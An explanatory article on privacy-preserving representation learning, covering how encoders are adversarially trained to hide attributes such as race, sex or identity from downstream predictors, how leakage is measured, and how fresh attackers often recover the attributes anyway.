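# Privacy-preserving representation learning and the limits of hiding attributes from downstream predictors

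## What does it mean to hide an attribute from every later predictor?

Privacy-preserving representation learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for ways to share data about people so that recipients can predict something useful, such as a diagnosis, but nobody can infer another attribute, such as race, sex or age. The person or institution holding the data keeps the original, which might be a photograph, a medical scan, a message or a row of a table, and shares a list of numbers computed from it. Researchers call this list a representation, or an embedding, and they call the function that computes it, usually a neural network, an encoder.

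*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) considers both automated decisions that must not depend on gender or race and data passed to a third party who must not learn a sensitive fact. The two problems share most of their mathematics. However, a lender who wants fair decisions has no reason to recover the attribute, while in the privacy problem someone may try to, using whatever classifier works best. The attribute therefore has to stay hidden even from predictors that nobody has trained yet.

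### Who shares, who receives and who attacks

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem in terms of a data owner, a vendor and an adversary. In one example, a shopper agrees to share past purchases with an online advertiser but does not want anyone to infer her age. The advertiser needs to predict a task label, such as whether she will respond to an advertisement. The adversary wants to infer her age, and may be the advertiser or anyone else who obtains the processed data.

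One of the two main settings where this happens in practice is split inference, in which a model runs partly on a person's device and partly on a company's server. *DRAG* (2025) formalizes this as a client model that maps the input to an intermediate representation, which the device sends to the cloud, and a server model that maps the representation to the output. Split inference has become attractive for large language models because they are too big to run whole on most devices. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) explains that the device can run a small initial segment of the model and the server the rest, so the server receives the numbers passed between two layers but never the user's text. The same paper presents an attack that reconstructs the text from those numbers, so withholding the raw input does not by itself keep much private.

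In the other setting, a data holder publishes embeddings for others to use. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) did this with *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, released through PhysioNet, a repository that gives credentialed researchers access to medical data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that other sites can build detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also show whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A participating site is a plausible attacker because it can use its own records of which patients had tubes to train a classifier, then apply it to everyone else's patients.

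Those known cases are the attacker's auxiliary data, which nearly every account of the threat includes in some form. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has a set of labelled records and can query the encoder for their representations. The attacker in He and colleagues' work needs no access to the encoder, because it already knows the attribute for part of the release. In both cases, the attacker then uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the attribute from the representation.

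A later predictor can often recover an attribute from an encoder's embeddings even if the encoder's designers never thought about that attribute. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports a test of five models that were not trained to tell men from women. A random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, predicted sex from their embeddings with a balanced accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Leakage varies a good deal with the kind of data. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) reports more moderate rates, 62 to 69%, for predicting demographic attributes from embeddings that identify people by how they type or touch a screen.

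Encryption has a different aim. Under a cryptographic protocol such as Delphi, which *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) cites, the server computes an answer without learning the input at all. Here, the recipient reads every number in the representation and may train any model on them. Differential privacy (except the local variant, which a later section covers) limits how much one person's record can change a published result, so it permits inferences that follow from patterns in the population. Hiding an attribute means blocking one named inference even when a population pattern makes it possible.

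### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the column for race or age from a table does not hide that attribute if other columns depend on it. Edwards and Storkey describe the information as leaking back in through that dependence, and Zhao and colleagues call this redundant encoding. For example, a purchase history can indicate a person's age range even if the table has no age column.

Text and images have no column for an attribute such as race that could be deleted. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, using a sample in which race and sentiment were unrelated, so that knowing an author's race would not have helped. They then trained a new classifier to predict race from the encoder's output. It was right 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With an encoder trained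 to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, the figure was 71.5%. A model trained directly on the text to predict race reached 83.9%, so the encoders had discarded some of the signal, but far from all of it.

An automatic method assigned these race labels using the author's location and the words of the tweet, so they are unusually easy to predict from the language, as Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge. But gender and age, for which they had manual annotations, also leaked, at 60.1% and 59.4%, even though the training data had been balanced.

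### Defining leakage

X is the input, Y the task label, S the sensitive attribute and Z the representation. For simplicity, Y and S take only the values 0 and 1. "Group 1" means the people with S = 1.

The encoder computes Z from X, possibly with some added randomness. The notation S–X–Z expresses an assumption about this step: once X is fixed, Z has no further connection with S. In symbols,

Pr(Z | X, S) = Pr(Z | X).

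Whatever Z reveals about the attribute must therefore have been in the input. The assumption allows X to contain S as a column, but it requires the encoder to draw any noise it adds without regard to the person's group.

Let P₁ be the distribution of the representation Z in group 1 and P₀ its distribution in group 0. Z and the attribute S are independent when P₁ and P₀ are identical, meaning that any given representation is equally likely to occur in either group.

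To measure how far a representation falls short of independence, many papers use mutual information,

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the attribute in bits before seeing Z and H(S | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It equals zero exactly when Z and S are independent. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, for instance, train an encoder to make I(S; Z) small while keeping as much other information about X as possible, because they want representations for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

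Bits are awkward to interpret as a risk, however. Zhao and colleagues also define an inference advantage, which says directly what an attacker can do. Take any classifier h that reads Z and answers 0 or 1. Its true positive rate is the share of group 1 that it labels 1, and its false positive rate is the share of group 0 that it labels 1. The advantage is the largest gap between the two that any classifier can reach:

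Adv(Z) = max over h of ( Pr[h(Z) = 1 | S = 1] − Pr[h(Z) = 1 | S = 0] ).

The definition needs no absolute value because an attacker whose gap is negative can reverse its answers. The advantage is 1 when some classifier always identifies the group, and 0 when every classifier outputs "1" equally often in both groups, so that its output reveals nothing about the group.

Plain accuracy is a poorer measure because it depends on group sizes. If 95% of people belong to group 0, a classifier that always answers "0" is 95% accurate but has zero advantage. When the groups are equal in size, the two measures are equivalent, since the best attainable accuracy is (1 + Adv)/2. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if a later classifier beats chance, which on their balanced data means a positive advantage.

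### Why independence works against every predictor

The maximum in the definition runs over all classifiers, including ones nobody has invented. It is useful because there is a short way to calculate it, which Zhao and colleagues use in their proofs.

A classifier that answers 0 or 1 does nothing more than pick out a set B of representations, the ones it labels 1. Its true positive rate is P₁(B) and its false positive rate is P₀(B). Searching over all classifiers is thus the same as searching over all sets:

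Adv(Z) = max over B of ( P₁(B) − P₀(B) ).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. (For continuous data, the maximum is technically a supremum.) The best set contains every z that is more likely in group 1 than in group 0. When Z takes finitely many values, the distance is half the sum of |P₁(z) − P₀(z)| over all z.

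Suppose Z can be a, b or c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 1 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 0. The best attacker answers "1" on seeing a, "0" on seeing c, and either on seeing b. Its advantage is 0.3, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2. A larger network or longer training cannot improve on that. Randomising the answers does not help either, because a randomised classifier's advantage is an average of the advantages of deterministic classifiers, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

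Now let a recipient transform Z before using it, by feeding it through a function g. Any classifier h that works on g(Z) is also a classifier on Z, namely the one that first applies g and then h, and the maximum already took it into account. So

Adv(g(Z)) ≤ Adv(Z).

This is one form of the data processing inequality. The mutual information version is I(S; g(Z)) ≤ I(S; Z), and both versions hold even if g adds noise that does not depend on S. The same reasoning applies to the encoder, so Adv(Z) ≤ Adv(X), which means an encoder can remove information about the attribute but cannot add any.

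If Z is independent of S, then Adv(Z) = 0, and no later processing can raise it. Researchers value independence because this guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's architecture, computing power or quantity of auxiliary data, including against better classifiers developed later.

This protection holds only if the attacker has Z and nothing else that bears on the same person's attribute, which Zhao and colleagues state as an assumption of their analysis. Auxiliary data about other people do not weaken it, because the attacker could use them only to learn how representations relate to groups, and under independence there is no such relation. But a second fact about the same person can undo the protection completely, as an example below shows.

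Independence is also easy to achieve if nothing else is required. Edwards and Storkey note that an encoder satisfies it trivially by outputting zero for everyone, and Zhao and colleagues add that random noise would work equally well. Removing an attribute is therefore always possible, and the question is what else the representation can keep. Most methods build this trade-off into training by rewarding the encoder for usefulness while a rival classifier is trained to predict the attribute.

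### What the task label gives away

Part of the answer depends only on the data, not on the encoder. For example, a dataset might contain two groups of 500 people, with a positive task label for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

| | Positive label | Negative label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Group 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Suppose the representation contains only the true label, Z = Y. An attacker who sees a positive label should guess group 1, and one who sees a negative label should guess group 0. This strategy is right for 300 people in group 1 and 300 in group 0, or 600 out of 1,000. Without the label, the attacker would be right half the time. The attacker's true positive rate is 0.6 and false positive rate is 0.4, so the advantage is 0.2, the same as the base-rate gap between the groups.

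Stadler and colleagues use the term "fundamental leakage" for what the task label alone reveals about an attribute. The data processing inequality makes this leakage a lower bound. If a recipient can compute Y without error from a representation, then Y is a function of that representation, so the representation's advantage must be at least 0.2. No encoder can therefore make a perfectly useful representation independent of S here. A later section covers how much accuracy the recipient has to give up to get below 0.2.

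The choice of measure affects how serious this looks. The label removes only about 0.03 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the group, which seems negligible compared with the attacker's 60% accuracy. The proofs of Zhao and colleagues imply that, with two equal groups, the mutual information never exceeds the advantage but can be far smaller. Stadler and colleagues use another measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's accuracy with the representation and its accuracy without it. Here that ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

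These measures can differ more sharply on real data. In the Adult census dataset, which is widely used in this field, Zhao and colleagues count 9,539 people with an income above $50,000 among 30,527 men, and 1,669 among 14,695 women. The rates are 31% and 11%, so the gap is again almost exactly 0.2, and so is the advantage of an attacker who learns only the income label. But men are the majority in both income brackets, so the attacker's best guess is "man" with or without the label, and it is right 67.5% of the time. Because the label doesn't improve the attacker's accuracy, a ratio of accuracies would show no leakage.

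In He and colleagues' hospital data, pneumothorax appears in about 88% of the X-rays that show a chest tube and 11% of those that do not, a gap of 0.77, which is near the opposite extreme. They express the leakage as an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random patient with a tube above one without, counting ties as half. For a binary label, the AUROC is 1/2 plus half the gap. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, and the label alone gives 0.6 in the running example.

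### Three things that "hidden" can mean

The label may already reveal part of the attribute, so researchers have used "hiding" to describe different goals. Anyone who claims that an attribute is hidden needs to specify which goal they mean.

**Z is independent of S.** This is the target discussed so far. An attacker who sees only the representation learns nothing about the group, not even what the task label would have revealed. In the running example, this independence rules out perfect prediction of Y.

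**Z is independent of S once Y is known.** Among people with the same label, the two groups' representations have the same distribution, so the representation reveals nothing about S beyond what the label reveals. Sharing the true label satisfies this target. The target suits a hospital that has authorised other sites to learn the diagnosis but doesn't want to disclose more about treatment than the diagnosis does.

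The running example shows how this differs from plain independence. Let Q₁ be the distribution of representations among people with a positive label and Q₀ the distribution among the rest. If the label accounts for everything Z reveals about the group, then

P₁ = 0.6 Q₁ + 0.4 Q₀ and P₀ = 0.4 Q₁ + 0.6 Q₀.

Subtracting gives P₁ − P₀ = 0.2 (Q₁ − Q₀). The attacker's advantage is 0.2 times the distance between the two label classes, so it never exceeds 0.2. Plain independence would require the left side to be zero, which forces Q₁ = Q₀, and then the representation carries no information about the task. He and colleagues prove that a useful representation cannot meet both targets for any data in which the task and the attribute are associated.

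Neither target is a weaker form of the other. He et al. give an example in which Y and S are two independent fair coins and Z records whether they differ. Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of S, so it is independent of S. But an attacker who knows both Z and Y can recover S with certainty. The condition about outside facts covers this failure, which is a realistic worry because a data holder may well publish task labels alongside the embeddings for recipients to train on.

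**S is hidden from a restricted class of predictors.** This version takes the maximum advantage, or a similar measure of success, over a limited family of classifiers instead of all classifiers. The most common family is linear predictors, which form a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. A representation has linear guardedness when no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (the class that includes the usual training losses). He and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give an equivalent condition that is much easier to check: the average representation must be the same in both groups.

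A representation can have the same average in both groups and still reveal the attribute. Let Z be a single number that is always 0 in group 0 and is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1. Both averages are zero, so the attribute is linearly guarded, but an attacker who uses only the absolute value of Z can identify everyone's group. Even a rule that answers "group 1" whenever Z exceeds 0.5 catches half of that group with no false alarms, an advantage of 0.5. This is possible because the guarantee concerns average loss and does not cover every threshold on a linear score.

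The data processing inequality doesn't help here either. It covers the family of all classifiers because a transformation followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, but a transformation followed by a linear classifier need not be linear. Squaring Z in this example gives 0 for one group and 1 for the other, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. A guarantee against a restricted class therefore depends on predicting what recipients will do with Z. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that downstream users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to obscure it, which leaves auditors and regulators unsure what they could certify.

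## How is an encoder trained to hide an attribute?

Training minimises a measure of how much the representation reveals about the attribute. The methods differ mainly in how they compute this measure.

### From prototypes to an adversary

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) compares the two groups directly. It replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities over K "prototypes", points in the same space as the data. The closer a record lies to a prototype, the higher that prototype's probability. Training moves the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. The first measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the record, and the second measures how badly they predict the task label. The third concerns the attribute and adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities.

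The protection this gives depends on what the recipient gets. If the recipient gets a single prototype, drawn at random from the person's probabilities, a zero difference makes Z independent of S. If the recipient gets the whole list of probabilities, a zero difference only makes the two groups' average lists equal, which is the weaker, linear kind of hiding. Zemel and colleagues used a linear classifier on the list, and their proof that both groups receive positive decisions at the same average rate depends on the classifier being linear. They imagined an impartial party building the encoder and a vendor working only with its output, but the vendor could train a nonlinear model instead.

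Edwards and Storkey kept the three-part loss but replaced the comparison of averages with a neural network, the training adversary, which learns to predict S from Z. Its success measures how strongly S and Z depend on each other, and this measure adapts as the representation changes. Z also no longer has to be a set of cluster memberships. The reconstruction and prediction terms are optional. Edwards and Storkey dropped the prediction term when they removed surnames from pictures of faces, because there was no task label.

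### One step of adversarial training

The simplest version has an encoder, a task classifier and a training adversary. Let L_Y be the task classifier's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct label, and L_S the same loss for the adversary. Training looks for

min over encoder and task classifier, max over adversary, of L_Y − λ L_S.

The adversary can increase this expression only by reducing its own loss, so it learns to predict S as well as it can. The encoder reduces the expression by lowering the task classifier's loss and raising the adversary's. The weight λ controls the trade-off between these two goals.

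One step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of people whose Y and S are known.
2. The task classifier and the adversary make their predictions, which give L_Y and L_S.
3. The optimiser adjusts the task classifier to lower L_Y and the adversary to lower L_S.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower L_Y and raise L_S.

With θ for the encoder's parameters and μ for the step size, the last adjustment is

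θ ← θ − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_S/∂θ).

Suppose that increasing one encoder weight slightly would raise L_Y at a rate of 0.3 and L_S at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training increases the weight even though this raises the task loss L_Y. With λ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.05 = +0.25, so training decreases the weight.

Edwards and Storkey alternate, updating the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next. A popular shortcut updates all the networks in one pass. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, developed it to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, work on another. The kind of image plays the role of S. They put a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer leaves the representation unchanged. On the backward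 pass, which computes how each parameter affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. Ordinary software that can only minimise a loss can then carry out all the updates above. Without the minus sign, the encoder would learn to make the groups easier to tell apart.

After training, the data holder discards the adversary and uses the encoder. Song and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that all known censoring methods require someone to name the attribute in advance and the training data to contain inputs that have it.

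### What unlimited classifiers would achieve

Zhao and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the task classifier and the adversary can be any function of Z, and the losses are averages over the whole population. A classifier's cross-entropy loss then equals H(Y | Z) plus a penalty for every departure from the true probabilities Pr(Y | Z). The best classifier reports those probabilities and its loss is exactly H(Y | Z). The same holds for the adversary and S. Both classifiers drop out of the problem, and the encoder alone has to minimise

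H(Y | Z) − λ H(S | Z).

In the running example of two groups of 500, with positive rates of 60% and 40%, sharing the true label gives H(Y | Z) = 0 and H(S | Z) = 0.971 bits, for a total of −0.971λ. Sharing a constant gives 1 − λ, which is lower only when λ exceeds about 34. At any smaller weight, the label scores better than the constant, even though the label gives an attacker 60% accuracy and the constant reveals nothing, because the label leaks only 0.029 bits. Even with a perfect optimiser, how well the attribute is hidden therefore depends on λ.

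Zhao and colleagues also convert the remaining uncertainty into a guarantee about attackers. Write H* for H(S | Z). For a binary attribute, any attacker who knows nothing else about the person's attribute makes errors at a rate of at least

H* / (2 log₂(6/H*)).

For the proof, let e be the attacker's error rate and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) the uncertainty about whether a guess is wrong. Anyone who knows the guess and whether it is wrong knows S, so the uncertainty about S after seeing the guess is at most h(e). By the data processing inequality, that uncertainty is also at least H*, so h(e) ≥ H*. Solving for e requires the inverse of h, which has no simple formula, so the last step replaces that inverse with a simpler expression that is never larger.

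That replacement makes the guarantee much weaker where the protection is best. If H* = 1 bit, the groups are equal in size and Z reveals nothing, so every attacker is wrong 50% of the time, but the formula guarantees an error rate of only 1/(2 log₂ 6), or about 19%. When Z is the true label in the running example, the formula gives about 18%, while the exact inverse gives 40%, which is the best attacker's actual error rate. It is therefore better to invert h numerically when applying the result.

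A more serious problem is that nobody knows H* for a real encoder. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues replace it with the loss of the best adversary their algorithm found. An imperfect adversary's loss is higher than H*, so the substitution overstates the protection. If a poor adversary learns nothing on balanced data, its loss is 1 bit and the formula gives a minimum error of 19%, even if a better attacker could infer everyone's attribute correctly.

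### Where the idealisation breaks down

The theory's unlimited adversary would be useless on a finite dataset. If 10,000 people in the training set all have different representations, it can memorise their groups and reach zero loss, even if Z reveals little about the groups of new people. Practitioners therefore need an adversary that is limited enough to generalise, but the theorem doesn't cover what a less limited attacker would find. The encoder can also overfit by hiding the attribute better for people in the training set than for others.

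*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) derives adversarial training as an approximation to penalising the mutual information I(S; Z). On the population, the adversary's loss L_S is never below H(S | Z), so H(S) − L_S never exceeds I(S; Z). A limited adversary can therefore underestimate the leakage but not overestimate it. The encoder is trained to lower this estimate, which it can do by removing information about S from Z or by encoding it in a form this adversary doesn't detect.

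Training the adversary for longer should narrow the gap, and *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this may help. But Edwards and Storkey warn that the encoder gets only weak gradients from a very competent adversary and uninformative ones from an incompetent adversary. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped. They offer no proof that the alternating procedure converges.

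*Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on synthetic speech, reports that with gradient reversal, one unusual example can produce a very large gradient in the adversary and destabilize training. It reports capping the gradient's size as a remedy.

Another option is to train a new adversary once a candidate encoder is ready. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does this as part of a fairness test. The adversary is trained to maximise its inference advantage. For binary answers, this equals the absolute covariance between the answer and the attribute, divided by the variance of the attribute, which is a convenient training objective.

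### Making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong

An encoder rewarded for raising L_S may make the adversary confidently wrong, which is not the same as hiding the attribute, since an attacker can reverse reliably wrong answers. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives a subtler example with three possible values, where the first is correct. An adversary that assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 has the same loss as one that assigns 0.33 to each, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct value. But the first set still favours some values over others.

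Their maximum-entropy variant trains the adversary as before but trains the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform over the possible values of S. The encoder's update doesn't use the true value of S, so the encoder can also learn from people whose attribute is unrecorded.

Ordinary adversarial training and the maximum-entropy version have the same goal when the adversary is optimal, because the average entropy of the adversary's output is then H(S | Z). They differ before the adversary is optimal, which Roy and Boddeti illustrate with a game in which each of the three networks is a single weight. The labels are unrelated to the input, so the solution is for all three weights to be zero. With the task classifier's weight fixed at zero, ordinary adversarial training circles the solution without reaching it, while the maximum-entropy version converges. On Extended Yale B, a set of face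 photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, the person could be identified with 89% accuracy after either kind of training. An attacker recovered the lighting direction 57% of the time after ordinary adversarial training and 40% after the maximum-entropy version.

A uniform output indicates independence only if the groups are equally common. In the Adult census data, 67.5% of people are men, so if the representation were independent of sex, an accurate adversary would assign everyone a 67.5% probability of being a man. A probability of 50% would mean that the representation had shifted the odds towards women.

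The maximum-entropy variant was also less stable in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Adult. At λ = 5, gradient reversal kept 83.9% accuracy on the income task, and the adversary predicted sex with 67.6% accuracy, about what it would get by always predicting "man". With the maximum-entropy method, task accuracy fell to 78.9%, and the adversary's accuracy averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 17 points over ten runs. The lower average doesn't indicate better privacy, because an attacker can do better by ignoring Z and always guessing "man". The convergence seen in the three-weight game evidently doesn't carry over to full-sized networks.

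### Objectives without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues replace the adversary's underestimate with an upper bound on the leakage. Under the assumption S–X–Z,

I(S; Z) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | S) = I(X; Z) + H(X | Z, S) − H(X | S).

The last term depends only on the data. To handle the middle one, they train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and S together. The decoder's loss R, measured as the average −log probability it gives to the true input, is never below H(X | Z, S), so

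I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) + R − H(X | S).

Training lowers the first two terms along with the task loss. The decoder is given S, so any information about S in Z adds to the first term without improving the reconstruction, and dropping it lowers the loss. A weak decoder loosens the bound but never makes it underestimate the leakage. However, H(X | S) is unknown for real data, so the bound can be minimised but not used to calculate how many bits about S remain in Z. I(X; Z) must also be approximated, which Moyer and colleagues do by comparing pairs of people in each batch.

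On Adult, an attacker predicted sex from their representations with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for an adversarially trained encoder. Task accuracy was also slightly higher (84.2% compared with 83.1%). The attacker was still ten points more accurate than always guessing "man". Roy and Boddeti report only 67.7% attacker accuracy for the same adversarial method on the same dataset, so these figures evidently depend heavily on how each team trained its encoder and attacker.

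Moyer and colleagues' encoder adds random Gaussian noise to its output. The noise matters because a deterministic encoder that gives every input a different representation cannot remove any information about the attribute. Such an encoder could in principle be reversed, so I(S; Z) equals I(S; X) whatever its weights are, and training can only make the attribute harder to find. In *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection to using mutual information with deterministic networks, because the information between the input and a layer can be constant or infinite regardless of training.

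One solution is a layer of neurons that each output a random bit. The network computes the probability that each neuron outputs 1, then draws the bit. Averaging a neuron's probabilities within each group defined by the hidden attribute S is enough to calculate how much its bit reveals about S. Training can penalise this quantity directly, without an adversary or decoder.

Cerrato and colleagues add up the information each neuron carries about the group and present the sum as an upper bound for the layer, but it isn't always one. For example, two neurons might each be 1 half the time in both groups, but always agree in group 0 and always differ in group 1. Neither reveals anything by itself, so the sum is zero, yet together they identify everyone's group. A second version of the method avoids this error by counting how often each pattern of bits occurs in each group. But ten neurons have 1,024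 possible patterns and thirty have over a billion, so counting is reliable only for small layers.

### Focal entropy: a method from 2025

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) adapts the maximum-entropy approach to attributes with many values, such as identity. The encoder produces two lists of numbers, one for the task and a "residual" meant to hold the private information. Each list has a classifier that encourages the encoder to put the intended information there and an adversary that discourages it from including the other kind. The adversaries are added after a warm-up phase. Once training is done, the data holder discards the residual and shares only the task list.

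Focal entropy is a new target for the adversary's output. It concentrates on the k attribute values most similar to the true one, rather than requiring equal probabilities over all values. These similar values are the hardest to tell apart, so the encoder can make the adversary confuse them with less distortion of the representation.

Klein and Nabi tested focal entropy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes that form 20 superclasses of five. The task is to predict the superclass while hiding the exact class, a simulated privacy problem that Roy and Boddeti devised. With k = 5, Klein and Nabi's formula sets a target of 19% for each of the five similar classes and about 0.05% for each of the rest. If the similar classes are those of the same superclass, this is close to what the superclass alone would reveal. Plain entropy trains the encoder to hide the superclass too, which conflicts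 with the task. Focal entropy reached 82% accuracy on the task and plain entropy 70%, with an attacker accuracy of 16% in both cases, and this conflict probably explains much of the difference.

Klein and Nabi compare the 16% with an ideal of 1%, which no method could reach at this level of usefulness. This is because an attacker who predicts the superclass correctly 82% of the time and then picks one of its five classes at random is right 16.4% of the time. The table below compares the main results with what an attacker could achieve through simple guesses of this kind.

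| Dataset | Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker accuracy | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Superclass | Exact class | 82% | 16% | 16% (from predicted superclass) |
| CelebA | 40 facial attributes | Identity | 90% | under 1% | 0.01% (uniform) |
| Adult | Income | Sex | 85% | 62% | 67.5% (always "man") |
| Extended Yale B | Identity | Lighting direction | 90% | 20% | 20% (uniform) |

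On Adult, the attacker's accuracy is again lower than guessing without the representation would achieve, so the result can't show that focal entropy hides more than its rivals, whose attackers scored 65 to 68%. The comparison on a fifth dataset, of German credit records, is also doubtful, because the published figures for the earlier maximum-entropy method disagree. Klein and Nabi report 80% task accuracy and 70% attacker accuracy for focal entropy, against 72% and 80% for maximum entropy. Roy and Boddeti's own figures for maximum entropy are 86.3% and 72.7%, which would make it clearly more useful than focal entropy while revealing only slightly more about the hidden attribute.

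The most impressive result is on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Without the adversarial terms, an attacker identified the person 75% of the time. Adding them cut this to under 1% and lowered task accuracy by one point, while plain entropy left it at 6.1%. Klein and Nabi then trained an attacker with about twice the capacity of the one used in training, and it identified 0.9% of people, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary attacker. A rate of 0.9% is still about ninety times better than picking a celebrity at random. Some of this leakage is unavoidable, because a combination of 40 facial attributes already narrows down who someone is.

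## If the training adversary fails, is the attribute gone?

When a training adversary does no better than guessing, the representation may no longer contain the attribute, or the adversary may have failed to find it. To tell these apart, a researcher can freeze the trained encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output.

### A fresh attacker on a frozen encoder

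Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on the tweet encoders described earlier, which leaked race, gender and age when trained without safeguards. They retrained the encoders with gradient reversal. Each encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and its final state served as the representation. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer.

After training, Elazar and Goldberg discarded the adversary and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the encoder's output, without access to the tweets or the encoder. The attacker was trained and tested on encodings of the same 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets as the adversary. They consider this the worst case for an attacker, because the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in those training tweets.

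With sentiment as the task and race as the hidden attribute, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The fresh attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Censoring did lower the attacker's accuracy, which was 64.5% without it. Because the groups are equal in size, these accuracies correspond to advantages of 0.29 without censoring, 0.12 with it, and 0.19 on the unseen tweets. Sentiment accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 64.7%. But the encoder still retained some information about the attribute, even though the adversary's score suggested it had removed everything. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. With mention detection as the task, fresh attackers predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%.

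Overfitting probably doesn't explain why attackers succeed where the adversary fails, because the attributes were still readable in the tweets the adversary had trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, but they would have scored about 50% if the encoder had removed the attributes from its training tweets and only failed on new ones. A more likely explanation is that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on representations that stay fixed.

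A stronger adversary might help, and Elazar and Goldberg tried several. Enlarging the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 reduced the leakage of gender and age but not of race. Raising the adversary's weight λ to 5 stopped the encoder from learning sentiment at all. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. In a harder version of the data, where race and sentiment were correlated, enlarging the adversary to 5,000 units raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%.

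Some authors are also far more exposed than the average of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds and looked for test tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. There were 946 of these, and the attackers were right about 776, or 82%, though someone with the output of only one encoder could not take this vote. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than those on which they split evenly. Rare words may have received too few updates during training for the encoder to lose their association with one group.

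### Does the leak carry over to new data?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what such attackers learn in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. An attacker picks up any correlation between representations and groups, including accidental ones that exist only in one sample. The age and gender data came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a random split can put the same person's tweets in both the training and test sets. An attacker could then do well by recognising individual users' habits without learning anything general about men and women.

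Barrett and colleagues set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. On these, the attackers only just beat chance against the censored encoders, with 53.7% accuracy for gender and 53.5% for age. On two new samples of tweets, the same attackers reached 52.6% and 50.7% for gender. On hotel reviews, blogs and other social media, accuracy was mostly indistinguishable from guessing, although the age attacker reached 55.1% on blogs. They concluded that the leakage reflected patterns specific to one sample.

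This is a fair warning that the age and gender figures probably overstate what an attacker could learn about a stranger. It is weaker as a defence of adversarial training, because the attackers on the *uncensored* encoders transferred just as badly. The age attacker scored 67.9% on new authors from the same corpus but 50.6% on blogs. The poor transfer therefore reflects the encoder, the attacker and the change of data, and is not evidence that censoring worked. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the original finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

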